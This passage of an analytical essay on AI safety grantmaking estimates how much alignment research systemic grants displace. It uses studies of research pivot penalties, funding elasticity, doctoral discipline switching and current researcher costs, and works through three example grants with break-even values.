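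Some large moves never lead to a publication. Virtually all preprints with the smallest pivots became published papers within five years, but only two-thirds of those with the largest did. Counting the rest as failures lowers the chance of a hit by another third. (The paper's supplement puts this at two-thirds, which looks like a slip, since its own formula gives one-third.)

The penalty appears in 93.5 percent of 153 fields, in small and large teams, at every career stage, and with or without a grant. The method is harder to apply to machine learning, because publication databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so a computer scientist can appear to change direction without doing so. The three largest fields with no penalty are all small branches of computer science. The larger branches show the usual penalty, but a funder should be wary of calculating exactly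 how far someone has pivoted if they publish mainly at conferences.

The pandemic was a test of whether the penalty disappears when many scientists turn to an urgent new problem. Hill and colleagues judged papers from 2020 by the journals that published them, because citations had not yet accumulated. Authors who had moved further from their earlier work to study COVID-19 still did worse, even in larger teams and with new coauthors. But the penalty appeared in only 59.5 percent of the 111 fields with enough COVID-19 papers, compared with 89.5 percent of 149 fields for other research that year. Newcomers may lose less on a topic where nobody has a long head start. The difference could also be partly noise, since a field needed only 20 papers to be included, and estimates from so few papers will often have the wrong sign.

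### People who choose to move and people who have to

Researchers who move far may differ from those who don't. When Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers only with their other papers, the penalty shrank by between a third and a half, depending on the sample. If the 40 percent drop for entering a new field shrank by the same proportion, it would be 22 to 27 percent, and k would be about three-quarters.

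Most of these moves were voluntary, and people presumably moved because they had a promising idea. A systemic researcher whose grant falls through has less choice. Hill and colleagues studied a closer case by following 18,505 researchers who had more than once cited someone else's paper that a journal later retracted. After the retraction, these researchers' average pivot grew by 0.037 and their chance of a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points, compared with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. For a given pivot distance, that is roughly four times the drop found within careers in general.

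Taken literally, this would mean that researchers who have to move do far worse than those who choose to. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a retraction also makes some of a researcher's knowledge worthless, whereas a forecaster who loses a grant still knows how to train models. The average move was very small, so nobody knows whether the same rate applies to a change of field. Still, the result is a reason not to estimate q from people like Chen and Khan, who chose to move into alignment and did very well there.

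The people counted in p fall between researchers who change field voluntarily and those who are forced to. They have lost their first choice, but they then choose alignment over their other options, and an alignment employer or funder selects them. Their q should therefore be higher than the average for the team they would have joined.

### The price of persuading a scientist to move

A funder could also try to attract people who still have other work. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers, who later co-wrote the survey of professors about grant design, estimated what this costs in medical research. The NIH lets scientists propose almost any project, but it also issues calls for proposals on particular topics and sets money aside for them. Myers used an algorithm to score how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier publications, based on the rare terms they shared. He examined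 how this score and the money on offer affected whether the scientist applied. Of about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, only about one in 1,800 led to an application.

A funding call that offers more money also attracts more rivals, which discourages some scientists from applying, so the raw data understate how much money attracts them. To account for this, Myers predicted each scientist's chance of applying to a call, added up those chances to get the number of rivals a scientist would expect, and repeated the analysis with that number included.

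Similarity mattered much more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The NIH would have had to offer four times as much to make a scientist change direction by one standard deviation. The working paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the figure as an extra $1 million a year.

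A change of one standard deviation is small. For someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine on monkeys next and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. In the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) gives the elasticity as about 0.1, so 10 percent more money changes the similarity by about 1 percent.

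If the same multiple applied in AI, alignment organizations would have to pay $1 million instead of $250,000 for a year's work from someone who already had funding in another field. The multiple in AI is probably lower, because a single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a machine-learning researcher can run a different experiment on the same computers. But scientists also stay in their field because of what they know and enjoy, and these reasons may be just as strong in AI.

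The result also matters for p. A call for forecasting projects will mostly attract people who already do similar work, and few established alignment researchers would leave their work for it. Rejected applicants who can find other funding for forecasting will usually prefer that to working on alignment.

Grant calls on chosen topics can still be worth the extra cost. Myers found that they attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset that cost. The grants led to at least as many publications as grants from open competitions, and the winners' change of direction lasted. If an alignment funder pays an extra $750,000 once to attract a researcher who then stays for five years at the usual $250,000 a year, the average cost per researcher-year is $400,000, which is high but much less than $1 million.

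### Changing discipline before a doctorate

People who have not yet specialized might lose less by moving. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied 171,347 applications to doctoral programs at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. Of these, 38.5 percent were to programs in a different subject from the applicant's last degree. Xiang and colleagues measured the distance between subjects by how differently researchers use words in their abstracts. The average move scored 0.305, about the same as going from physics to astronomy (0.32).

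After allowing for grades, test scores and other differences, an average move reduced the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15 percent. A fall of 0.06 in an applicant's grade-point average would have had the same effect. Those who enrolled also took longer to graduate, with a rate of graduating 10.7 percent lower in any given period. But they published and were cited about as much as other students. They were no more likely to be among the most successful, so there is no sign that outsiders fail more often but occasionally do extraordinary work.

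The evidence from students who change subject suggests that a junior researcher who moves into alignment might lose some months but eventually produce about as much as anyone else. This evidence is limited because the university had already turned away the switchers it thought least likely to succeed. Students who change subject may also differ from those who don't in ways that affect how long they take.

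Applicants did better if one of their recommenders worked in the field they wanted to enter. They lost about 1.1 percentage points from an average move without such a recommender and about 0.3 with one, a reduction of 74 percent. The difference was statistically significant on two of Xiang and colleagues' three measures of distance, but not on their main one.

Alignment employers also rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust. A systemic researcher who does a small joint project with an alignment researcher would gain a referee, which would raise p by making the systemic researcher easier to hire. They would also gain some knowledge of alignment, which would raise q. A funder who encourages such projects should therefore expect later systemic grants to the same people to displace more alignment work.

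### Physicists who did better after moving

An earlier study of physicists seems to contradict the pivot penalty. *Become a better you* (Yu, Szymanski and Jia, 2021) compared the topics of the first eight and last eight papers of 14,726 physicists, each of whom had published at least 16 papers in American Physical Society journals. The more a physicist's topics had changed, the more likely the later papers were to receive more citations than the early ones. Moves into fashionable fields did not explain the result, and physicists who changed direction published just as fast as those who did not.

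Both findings could be true, because Hill and colleagues compare a paper with its author's work from the previous three years, while Yu and colleagues compare the beginning of a career with its end. A physicist's first papers in a new field may do badly even if later ones do very well. Large changes of direction also seem to have happened gradually, so many of these physicists may never have moved as suddenly as a rejected systemic safety researcher would have to.

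Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who tried a new field and failed to publish enough. A funder estimating q has to include them. The correlations are strong, at 0.78 across whole careers and 0.92 for consecutive groups of papers, but they are between averages for many physicists, so they don't show that a particular physicist can expect to benefit from moving.

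An evaluator for The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, raised other objections to an earlier version of Hill and colleagues' paper. According to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025), the evaluator thought the paper underexplored the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the penalty, and questioned using journals instead of fields to measure distance.

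In the published version, Hill and colleagues find a similar penalty whether they count citations over two, five or ten years, so late rewards for bold work don't fully explain it. The penalty remains when they sort references into 154 fields instead of by journal, and when they compare papers by the same author in the same journal. The benefits of changing field are harder to establish. A security specialist who joins an alignment team may teach colleagues to distrust passing test results, which would improve their papers more than the specialist's own.

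### Whether citations measure what matters

A paper can get many citations without making AI systems safer, which is what funders want from alignment research. Newcomers may also get few citations only because nobody in the field knows them. If that fully explained the citation penalty, a funder could learn little about q from it.

Hill and colleagues found a similar penalty in measures that depend less on academic reputation. Patents cite papers with large pivots less often, and the stock market tends to value a listed company's new patent less when it is far from its inventors' earlier work. These results suggest that much of the loss is real, although neither measure has much to do with AI safety.

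The right measure of lost output also depends on the job. Average citations are a better guide for someone who will run a steady series of experiments. If the job is to find a new approach, highly cited papers matter more, and large pivots produced far fewer of them. Papers with small pivots were three to seven times as likely as papers with large ones to rank among the most cited, at cutoffs from the top 10 percent to the top 0.1 percent.

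For experimental work, a funder could measure q without counting citations, using the kind of scored task that Chen and colleagues gave to AI agents. It could pay some systemic researchers and some recent alignment hires to spend two weeks on the same problem, with the same AI agents, and compare their scores. This would cover only the first two weeks and problems with a clear score, but it would be much more relevant to alignment than any study of physicists or virologists.

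### The Alignment Project's first awards

The Alignment Project, the British-led fund that published a list of alignment problems for game theorists, aims to bring people from other fields into alignment research. Its first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, averages about £450,000 per project.

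The projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, but the announcement does not give the number of recipients who were new to alignment. One of the three projects it describes is from LawZero, a nonprofit that already works on safe AI. Another is by the economists Bergemann and Morris and their colleagues. In the third, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University are trying to make the results of AI training easier to predict.

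If most of the 60 recipients were newcomers to alignment, the funding round would be good evidence that outsiders can produce alignment proposals that experts want to fund. If most were already in the field, it would mainly show that alignment researchers were short of money. Anyone could roughly tell which is true by checking what each recipient published in the three years before applying.

Even the newcomers would not be typical of their fields, since only about one application in 13 succeeded. They could also choose projects that suited what they already knew. Silverstein, for instance, is applying a training method she helped develop. People who bring their old methods to a new problem change less than people who switch both, so their output is likely to overstate what others would achieve in an ordinary alignment job.

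Recipients can also discuss their work with the institute's own alignment researchers throughout the project. This should raise k, but it takes up the time of people who could be supervising others, and potential supervisors are already scarce. Two hours a week on each of 60 projects would add up to three full-time jobs.

The next group of researchers from outside alignment may need a different route into the field. When the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the awards in February 2026, a second round was due to open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Until those grants are available, p for most game theorists is probably in the lower half of the 0.03 to 0.20 range.

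### A short move and a long one

A researcher who trains language models to forecast could keep most of her methods if she moved to alignment experiments. The distance between closely related branches of computer science can be as low as 0.07 on Xiang and colleagues' measure. She would mainly have to learn about alignment itself. If she produces nothing for the three months this takes, k is 0.75 in her first year. If it takes the six months that MATS suggests for experimenters from outside the field, k is 0.5 in the first year but 0.83 over three years.

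A program analyst who moves to alignment theory has to change almost everything about his work. He is used to finding errors in existing programs, and would now have to prove things about AI systems that may not exist yet. Papers with the largest pivots get about a third as many citations as those with the smallest, and a third of such papers are never published. Multiplying the citation ratio by the share of papers that are published gives a k of about 0.23 for his first papers. He would probably do better in alignment experiments, where he could use his experience of building AI agents, and a sensible employer would steer him toward them.

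Both moves may be easier than similar moves in older sciences, because a young field has less for a newcomer to learn and the people already in it have not been there long. The researchers in Chen and colleagues' comparison averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, so a newcomer competing with people like them has much less experience to make up than one competing with virologists who have worked in their field for 20 years. The pivot penalty has also grown over time in 88 percent of fields, which is consistent with it increasing as knowledge accumulates.

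AI may also have reduced the penalty since 2020, when Hill and colleagues' data end. A researcher entering a new field today can ask a model to explain the field's literature or criticize an experiment. The researcher behind the HAWK attack, for example, was not a specialist.

However, much of what good alignment researchers know is not in any textbook, and the senior people who could teach it have little time. This hinders theorists and others who must choose their own questions more than it hinders people who run experiments someone else has planned. That fits MATS's view that Connectors hardly ever come from outside the field.

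The ranges below are judgments based on all this evidence. They apply to people who find alignment work and are as good in their own field as the marginal hire is in alignment, so *a* is 1 and *q* equals *k*. For anyone stronger or weaker, a funder should multiply the range by *a*.

| Move | q in the first year | Average q over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Agent experiments to alignment experiments | 0.7–0.95 | 0.9–1 |
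| Language-model forecasting to alignment experiments | 0.5–0.9 | 0.8–0.95 |
| Cyberdefense model development to alignment experiments | 0.5–0.85 | 0.75–0.95 |
| Game theory to alignment theory | 0.4–0.8 | 0.6–0.9 |
| Program analysis to alignment experiments | 0.25–0.6 | 0.5–0.85 |
| Program analysis to alignment theory | 0.1–0.35 | 0.2–0.6 |

The first-year figures apply if the researcher would return to systemic work after a year. If turning down the project would move the researcher into alignment for longer than that, a funder should use the three-year average and count the later years as part of the loss.

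An accurate estimate of q matters much more for short moves than for long ones. In the $1 million example with one candidate waiting, if the project employs four program analysts, each with a p of 0.05, lowering q from 0.8 to 0.3 reduces the loss to alignment only from 1.16 to 1.06. If it employs four forecasting modelers, each with a p of 0.4, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the loss from 1.8 to 2.44.

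## Estimating the cost of three systemic grants

A funder can use ranges for the diversion share (p) and relative output (q) to estimate how much alignment research a particular grant would displace. Suppose a foundation is considering three systemic grants of $1 million each. The first would pay four program analysts for a year to build tools that find and repair flaws in hospital software. The second would pay three machine-learning researchers to train a model that forecasts wars and epidemics, with about a quarter of the money going to computing. The third would fund one-year fellowships for ten doctoral students to work on cooperative AI.

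Some numbers in the estimates are much firmer than others, so each has a label. A *reported* number comes from a published source. An *inferred* number is a calculation from reported numbers or a judgment based on evidence. An *assumed* number is a guess that a funder should replace with a better one.

### What a researcher-year costs

The $250,000 in the earlier examples is probably too low for an American nonprofit today. METR (2026) offered $285,548 to $428,581 a year for an engineer to run the systems it tests AI agents on (reported), and it matches retirement contributions up to 8 percent of salary. If benefits, taxes, offices, support staff and computing add 40 percent to the salary (assumed), the engineer costs about $400,000 to $600,000 a year, with a midpoint of $500,000 (inferred).

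METR tests models rather than aligning them, but it hires from much the same pool as alignment organizations. A large-scale alignment research organization may cost more. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant to Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit, is guaranteed. If that money supported an average of 40 people for three years (assumed), each researcher-year would cost $900,000 (inferred), including a lot of computing and some money that Resolution will pass on to others.

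University research is much cheaper. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* describes a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The fellowship pays tuition, fees, a stipend of up to $40,000 a year and $10,000 for research expenses (reported). With tuition and overheads, a student might cost $100,000 a year (assumed). AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* provides a rough check. Stipends were 46 percent of that program's budget, and at that ratio a $40,000 stipend would mean a full cost of $87,000. Because students are still learning to do research, this estimate counts a year of their work as half a year of the marginal hire's (assumed).

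AI companies pay the most. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists a salary of $350,000 to $500,000, plus equity, which can be worth far more than the salary. The average in Fore (2026), *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, covers all employees, not just researchers. The figure in Hale (2026), *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, is per employee per month, which comes to more than $1.2 million a year. A figure of $1.5 million a year for an alignment researcher at such a company seems reasonable (inferred), before counting the computers they use.

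| Employer | Full cost per year | What $1 million buys | Output, in marginal-hire years |
|---|---|---|---|
| University (doctoral student) | $100,000 (assumed) | 10 student-years | 5 |
| Alignment nonprofit | $500,000 (inferred) | 2 researcher-years | 2 |
| Frontier laboratory | $1.5 million (inferred) | 0.67 researcher-years | 0.67 |

If money is scarce, the last column also shows how much alignment loses when the foundation makes any of the three systemic grants. The loss is more than seven times as large if the money would have funded doctoral students as it is if the money would have paid salaries at a frontier laboratory. But students need advisers, and few will finish within several years. Foundations also rarely pay salaries at AI companies. The estimates below therefore use the nonprofit figure, which cuts the loss in the earlier example with ten waiting candidates from four researcher-years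 to two.

### Inputs for the three grants

| Input | Program analysis | Forecasting | Fellowships | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (N) | 4 | 3 | 10 students | Assumed |
| Senior researchers among them | 1 | 1 | 0 | Assumed |
| Diversion share (p) | 0.01–0.08 | 0.10–0.40 | 0.15–0.45 for experimenters, 0.03–0.20 for theorists | Inferred |
| Output kept in the first year (k) | 0.25–0.6 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.7–0.95 for experimenters, 0.4–0.8 for theorists | Inferred |
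| Productivity in own field (a) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Assumed |

The fellowships would go to six agent experimenters, three game theorists and one institution researcher, roughly the mix in the Cooperative AI Foundation's published grants (inferred). The calculation leaves out the institution researcher because that person is very unlikely to enter technical alignment. For program analysts, it uses the range for a move to alignment experiments rather than theory.

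The middle estimates use the midpoint of each range. The low and high estimates set every input to its lowest or highest value at once, so the true figure is less likely to be near either end than readers may assume from the tables.

### Results under each constraint

When money is scarce, the low, middle and high estimates come from costs of $900,000, $500,000 and $400,000 per researcher-year.

When people are scarce, alignment loses N × p × q. For the forecasting grant, the middle estimate is

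3 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.53.

When supervision is scarce, the loss comes only from seniors and the juniors they could supervise. The assumed number of juniors is zero in the low estimate, one in the middle estimate and three in the high estimate. Organizations have money in this case, so the juniors' pay doesn't have to come out of the $1 million. For the forecasting grant, the middle estimate is 0.25 × (0.7 + 1), or about 0.43.

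Doctoral students are an exception, because a student whose adviser can supervise an alignment thesis needs no help from an alignment organization. The estimates assume that none, half or all of the fellows have such an adviser.

All the results are inferred. Each cell gives the low, middle and high loss, in years of work by a marginal hire.

| Grant | Scarce money | Scarce people | Scarce supervision |
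|---|---|---|---|
| Program analysis | 1.1 / 2 / 2.5 | 0.01 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0 / 0.06 / 0.29 |
| Forecasting | 1.1 / 2 / 2.5 | 0.15 / 0.53 / 1.08 | 0.05 / 0.43 / 1.56 |
| Fellowships | 1.1 / 2 / 2.5 | 0.33 / 0.85 / 1.52 | 0 / 0.42 / 1.52 |

The three grants cost the same if money is the scarce resource, but if people are scarce, the forecasting grant takes about seven times as much researcher time away from alignment as the program-analysis grant. That is still probably less than one researcher-year.

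When money is scarce, the fellowships could take more from alignment research than the table shows. A rejected student may write an alignment thesis on a university stipend, while the foundation's $1 million pays for two other researchers at a nonprofit. If every student who would turn to alignment had such a stipend, the middle estimate would be 2.85, because alignment would lose both the money and the students. The same applies to a forecaster whom an AI company would otherwise hire for its alignment team.

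### How likely each constraint is now

Recent statements by funders and employers mostly point to a shortage of people. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says the organization committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It also says the main limit on the organization's impact is its staff's time. But Coefficient Giving is making decisions faster, and approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

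Employers describe the same shortage. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story, quotes METR's founder, Beth Barnes, saying that METR can raise the money it needs but can't find enough people, even with salaries of up to $503,000. METR had 35 staff at the time. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments over six months, or about $2 million per employee. Resolution's grant includes $52 million that depends on a combination of successful hiring and computing needs, so some of that money is held back until more people are hired.

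Supervision is scarce too. Resolution's launch announcement says that a shortage of experienced researchers is one of the bottlenecks to spending money on alignment. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, but doesn't currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring. It acknowledges that this may reduce opportunities for juniors and make experienced researchers harder for others to find.

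Some of the shortage of people is still a shortage of money to pay them. Barnes wrote in an earlier appeal for donations (*ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*) that fundraising limited METR's recruiting to some degree because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. Small organizations may also have candidates they can't afford. *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reported that Forethought had a strong pool of applicants but might have to hire fewer researchers than it thought best. Forethought works on strategy rather than alignment, but a small alignment group could easily be in the same position.

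Money could also become scarce again. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of safety funding depended on AI companies going public. Anthropic has since gone public, so the wealth of many potential donors now depends on its share price. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter cited an estimate of 10 percent from Anthropic's Claude and would have guessed higher.

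A funder who is unsure which constraint applies can weight the three estimates by how likely each constraint is. If the assumed weights are 20 percent for scarce money, 50 percent for scarce people and 30 percent for scarce supervision, the expected loss is 0.46 for program analysis, 0.79 for forecasting and 0.95 for the fellowships. The chance that money is scarce accounts for 0.40 of the 0.46 for program analysis, so better evidence about whether program analysts could do alignment research would hardly change that estimate.

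### Which input changes the result most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values. It assumes that people are scarce, except in the last row.

| Input | Program analysis | Forecasting | Fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting candidates (H), from 0 to 2 | 0.08–2 | 0.53–2 | 0.85–2 |
| Diversion share (p) | 0.02–0.14 | 0.21–0.84 | 0.40–1.29 |
| Output kept after moving (k) | 0.05–0.11 | 0.38–0.68 | 0.70–0.99 |
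| A student's productivity (a), from 0.3 to 0.7 | – | – | 0.51–1.18 |
| Cost per researcher-year (C), if money is scarce | 1.1–2.5 | 1.1–2.5 | 1.1–2.5 |

The number of waiting candidates matters most for all three grants. If alignment organizations have two suitable candidates they can't afford to hire, the loss reaches its limit of 2, whoever works on the systemic project. A funder should therefore ask a few alignment organizations whom they would hire with another $500,000 before trying to estimate p more precisely.

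For the forecasting grant and the fellowships, p is still worth some effort to estimate. Interviewing three forecasters about their other job offers might take a day and could considerably narrow a range of 0.21 to 0.84. How much of their output they would keep after moving is harder to find out and matters about half as much.

### The break-even value

To decide whether to make a grant that takes 0.53 researcher-years from alignment, a funder has to compare that loss with the value of the systemic work. The *break-even value* is the loss to alignment divided by the number of systemic researcher-years the grant adds. If adding four systemic researcher-years takes 1.8 from alignment, as in the earlier example with one waiting candidate and a p of 0.25, each systemic researcher-year must be worth at least 1.8/4 = 0.45 of an alignment researcher-year.

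The comparison is with a year of work by the marginal alignment hire, not by one of the field's best researchers. These are the break-even values for the middle estimates, followed by the weighted average.

| Grant | Scarce money | Scarce people | Scarce supervision | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program analysis | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Forecasting | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Fellowships (per student-year) | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

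The fellowships' values look low because each covers only one year of a student's work. If students are also half as productive in cooperative AI as experienced researchers are, the foundation should double these values before comparing them with the other two grants.

A funder can often work out the break-even value without the full formula. When people are scarce, the loss is N × p × q and the grant adds N researcher-years, so the break-even value is simply

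p × q.

When money is scarce, each systemic researcher-year displaces a number of alignment researcher-years equal to its cost divided by the cost of one alignment researcher-year. The program analysts cost $250,000 a year each and alignment researchers at a nonprofit cost $500,000, so the ratio is 0.50. At a frontier laboratory's prices, it would be 0.17. If the money would otherwise support doctoral students in alignment, the ratio would be 1.25, and the foundation should fund the analysts only if it values a year of an analyst's work more than a year of a doctoral student's.

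The break-even value can also show whether a disagreement about talent matters. Suppose people are scarce and two of the foundation's advisers disagree about p for the forecasting grant, with one putting it at 0.4 and the other at 0.1. With q at 0.7, their break-even values are 0.28 and 0.07. Both should support the grant if they think a year of this forecasting research is worth half a year of alignment research, and both should oppose it if they think it is worth a fiftieth of a year. They need to settle p only if they value the work between 0.07 and 0.28.

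Many arguments about talent may really be about how valuable the research is. Abramovitch's main complaint about forecasting is that it has produced little for the money spent on it. Someone who agrees should reject the forecasting grant even if none of its researchers would work on alignment. Someone who thinks better forecasts could prevent a war might approve it even if all three researchers had alignment offers. Both should estimate what a year of forecasting research is worth, so that others can question the number.

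### Common errors

An estimate that uses the same p for everyone on a project probably treats a whole field as one talent pool. If the foundation used the forecasting researchers' p of 0.25 for the program analysts, it would estimate a loss of 0.43 when people are scarce, more than five times the 0.08 in the table. It can correct this by listing each post on the project and choosing p by role. For unfilled posts, it should use the job description and ask where the project plans to advertise.

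A group's average p is misleading when a grant pays only for its last few hires. Suppose a forecasting laboratory with ten researchers wants $1 million to hire three more. The ten may have an average p of 0.4 because several have published on alignment, while the three newcomers would come from finance and have a p of 0.1. Using the laboratory's average would give a loss of 0.84 instead of 0.21. A proposal that describes the founders at length but says little about the new posts can easily lead to this error. The funder should ask which posts the laboratory would drop if the grant were smaller, and estimate p for those.

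Average costs can be even further off. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) divides the value of the shares tied to employees' options and stock awards by about 5,300 employees and gets $43.9 million each. Early employees received much of their equity when the company was worth far less, so this figure is neither a yearly cost nor the cost of hiring one more researcher. A current job advertisement is a better guide to that hiring cost.

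Some estimates stop when the grant ends, so they count only losses and leave out anyone the grant brings into AI safety. Suppose each of the three forecasters has a 5 percent chance of moving into alignment afterward because of the grant. Someone who stays for three years produces 1.6 discounted years of output, as calculated earlier, so the expected gain is 3 × 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.24 years, and the net loss falls from 0.53 to 0.29. The funder should check the 5 percent assumption against what past grantees did.

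The terms of a grant can also prevent such moves. An earlier call for the Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowships said that funding would be renewed each year only if the student kept working on cooperative AI. A fellow who switched to alignment would have lost up to $40,000 a year. A funder who wants to count later alignment work as a benefit should let fellows change topic.

The last error is to ignore other funders who would pay anyway, which affects the benefits of a grant as well as its cost. Annie Ulichney, one of the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 fellows, already has a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. Suppose five of the ten students in the example have similar support and would each write the same thesis without the grant. The grant adds only five student-years of cooperative AI research. If people are scarce, the loss to alignment also halves, so the break-even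 value stays at about 0.08. If money is scarce, the foundation still spends the whole $1 million, so the break-even value doubles from 0.20 to 0.40.

Other funders may also pay for the alignment work. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* follows up small grants, including one that Timaeus sought in 2024. FutureSearch thinks that large institutional funding has greatly diluted the effect of such grants. If Coefficient Giving would cover an alignment organization's whole budget anyway, a grant to that organization saves Coefficient Giving money. When the grant goes to systemic work instead, alignment loses the two researcher-years only if Coefficient Giving would have spent those savings on other alignment work.

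Large recent grants for similar work suggest that another funder may support a project anyway. For example, Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so a foundation that supports research on AI trends should ask whether Coefficient Giving would fund the same project.

A foundation can also limit its grants to applicants who lack other funding. The Future of Life Institute's fellowship accepts existing doctoral students only if they would not otherwise have funding for research on AI existential safety. Or a foundation can make smaller awards that don't pay a student's living costs a second time, such as the expense budgets in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*.
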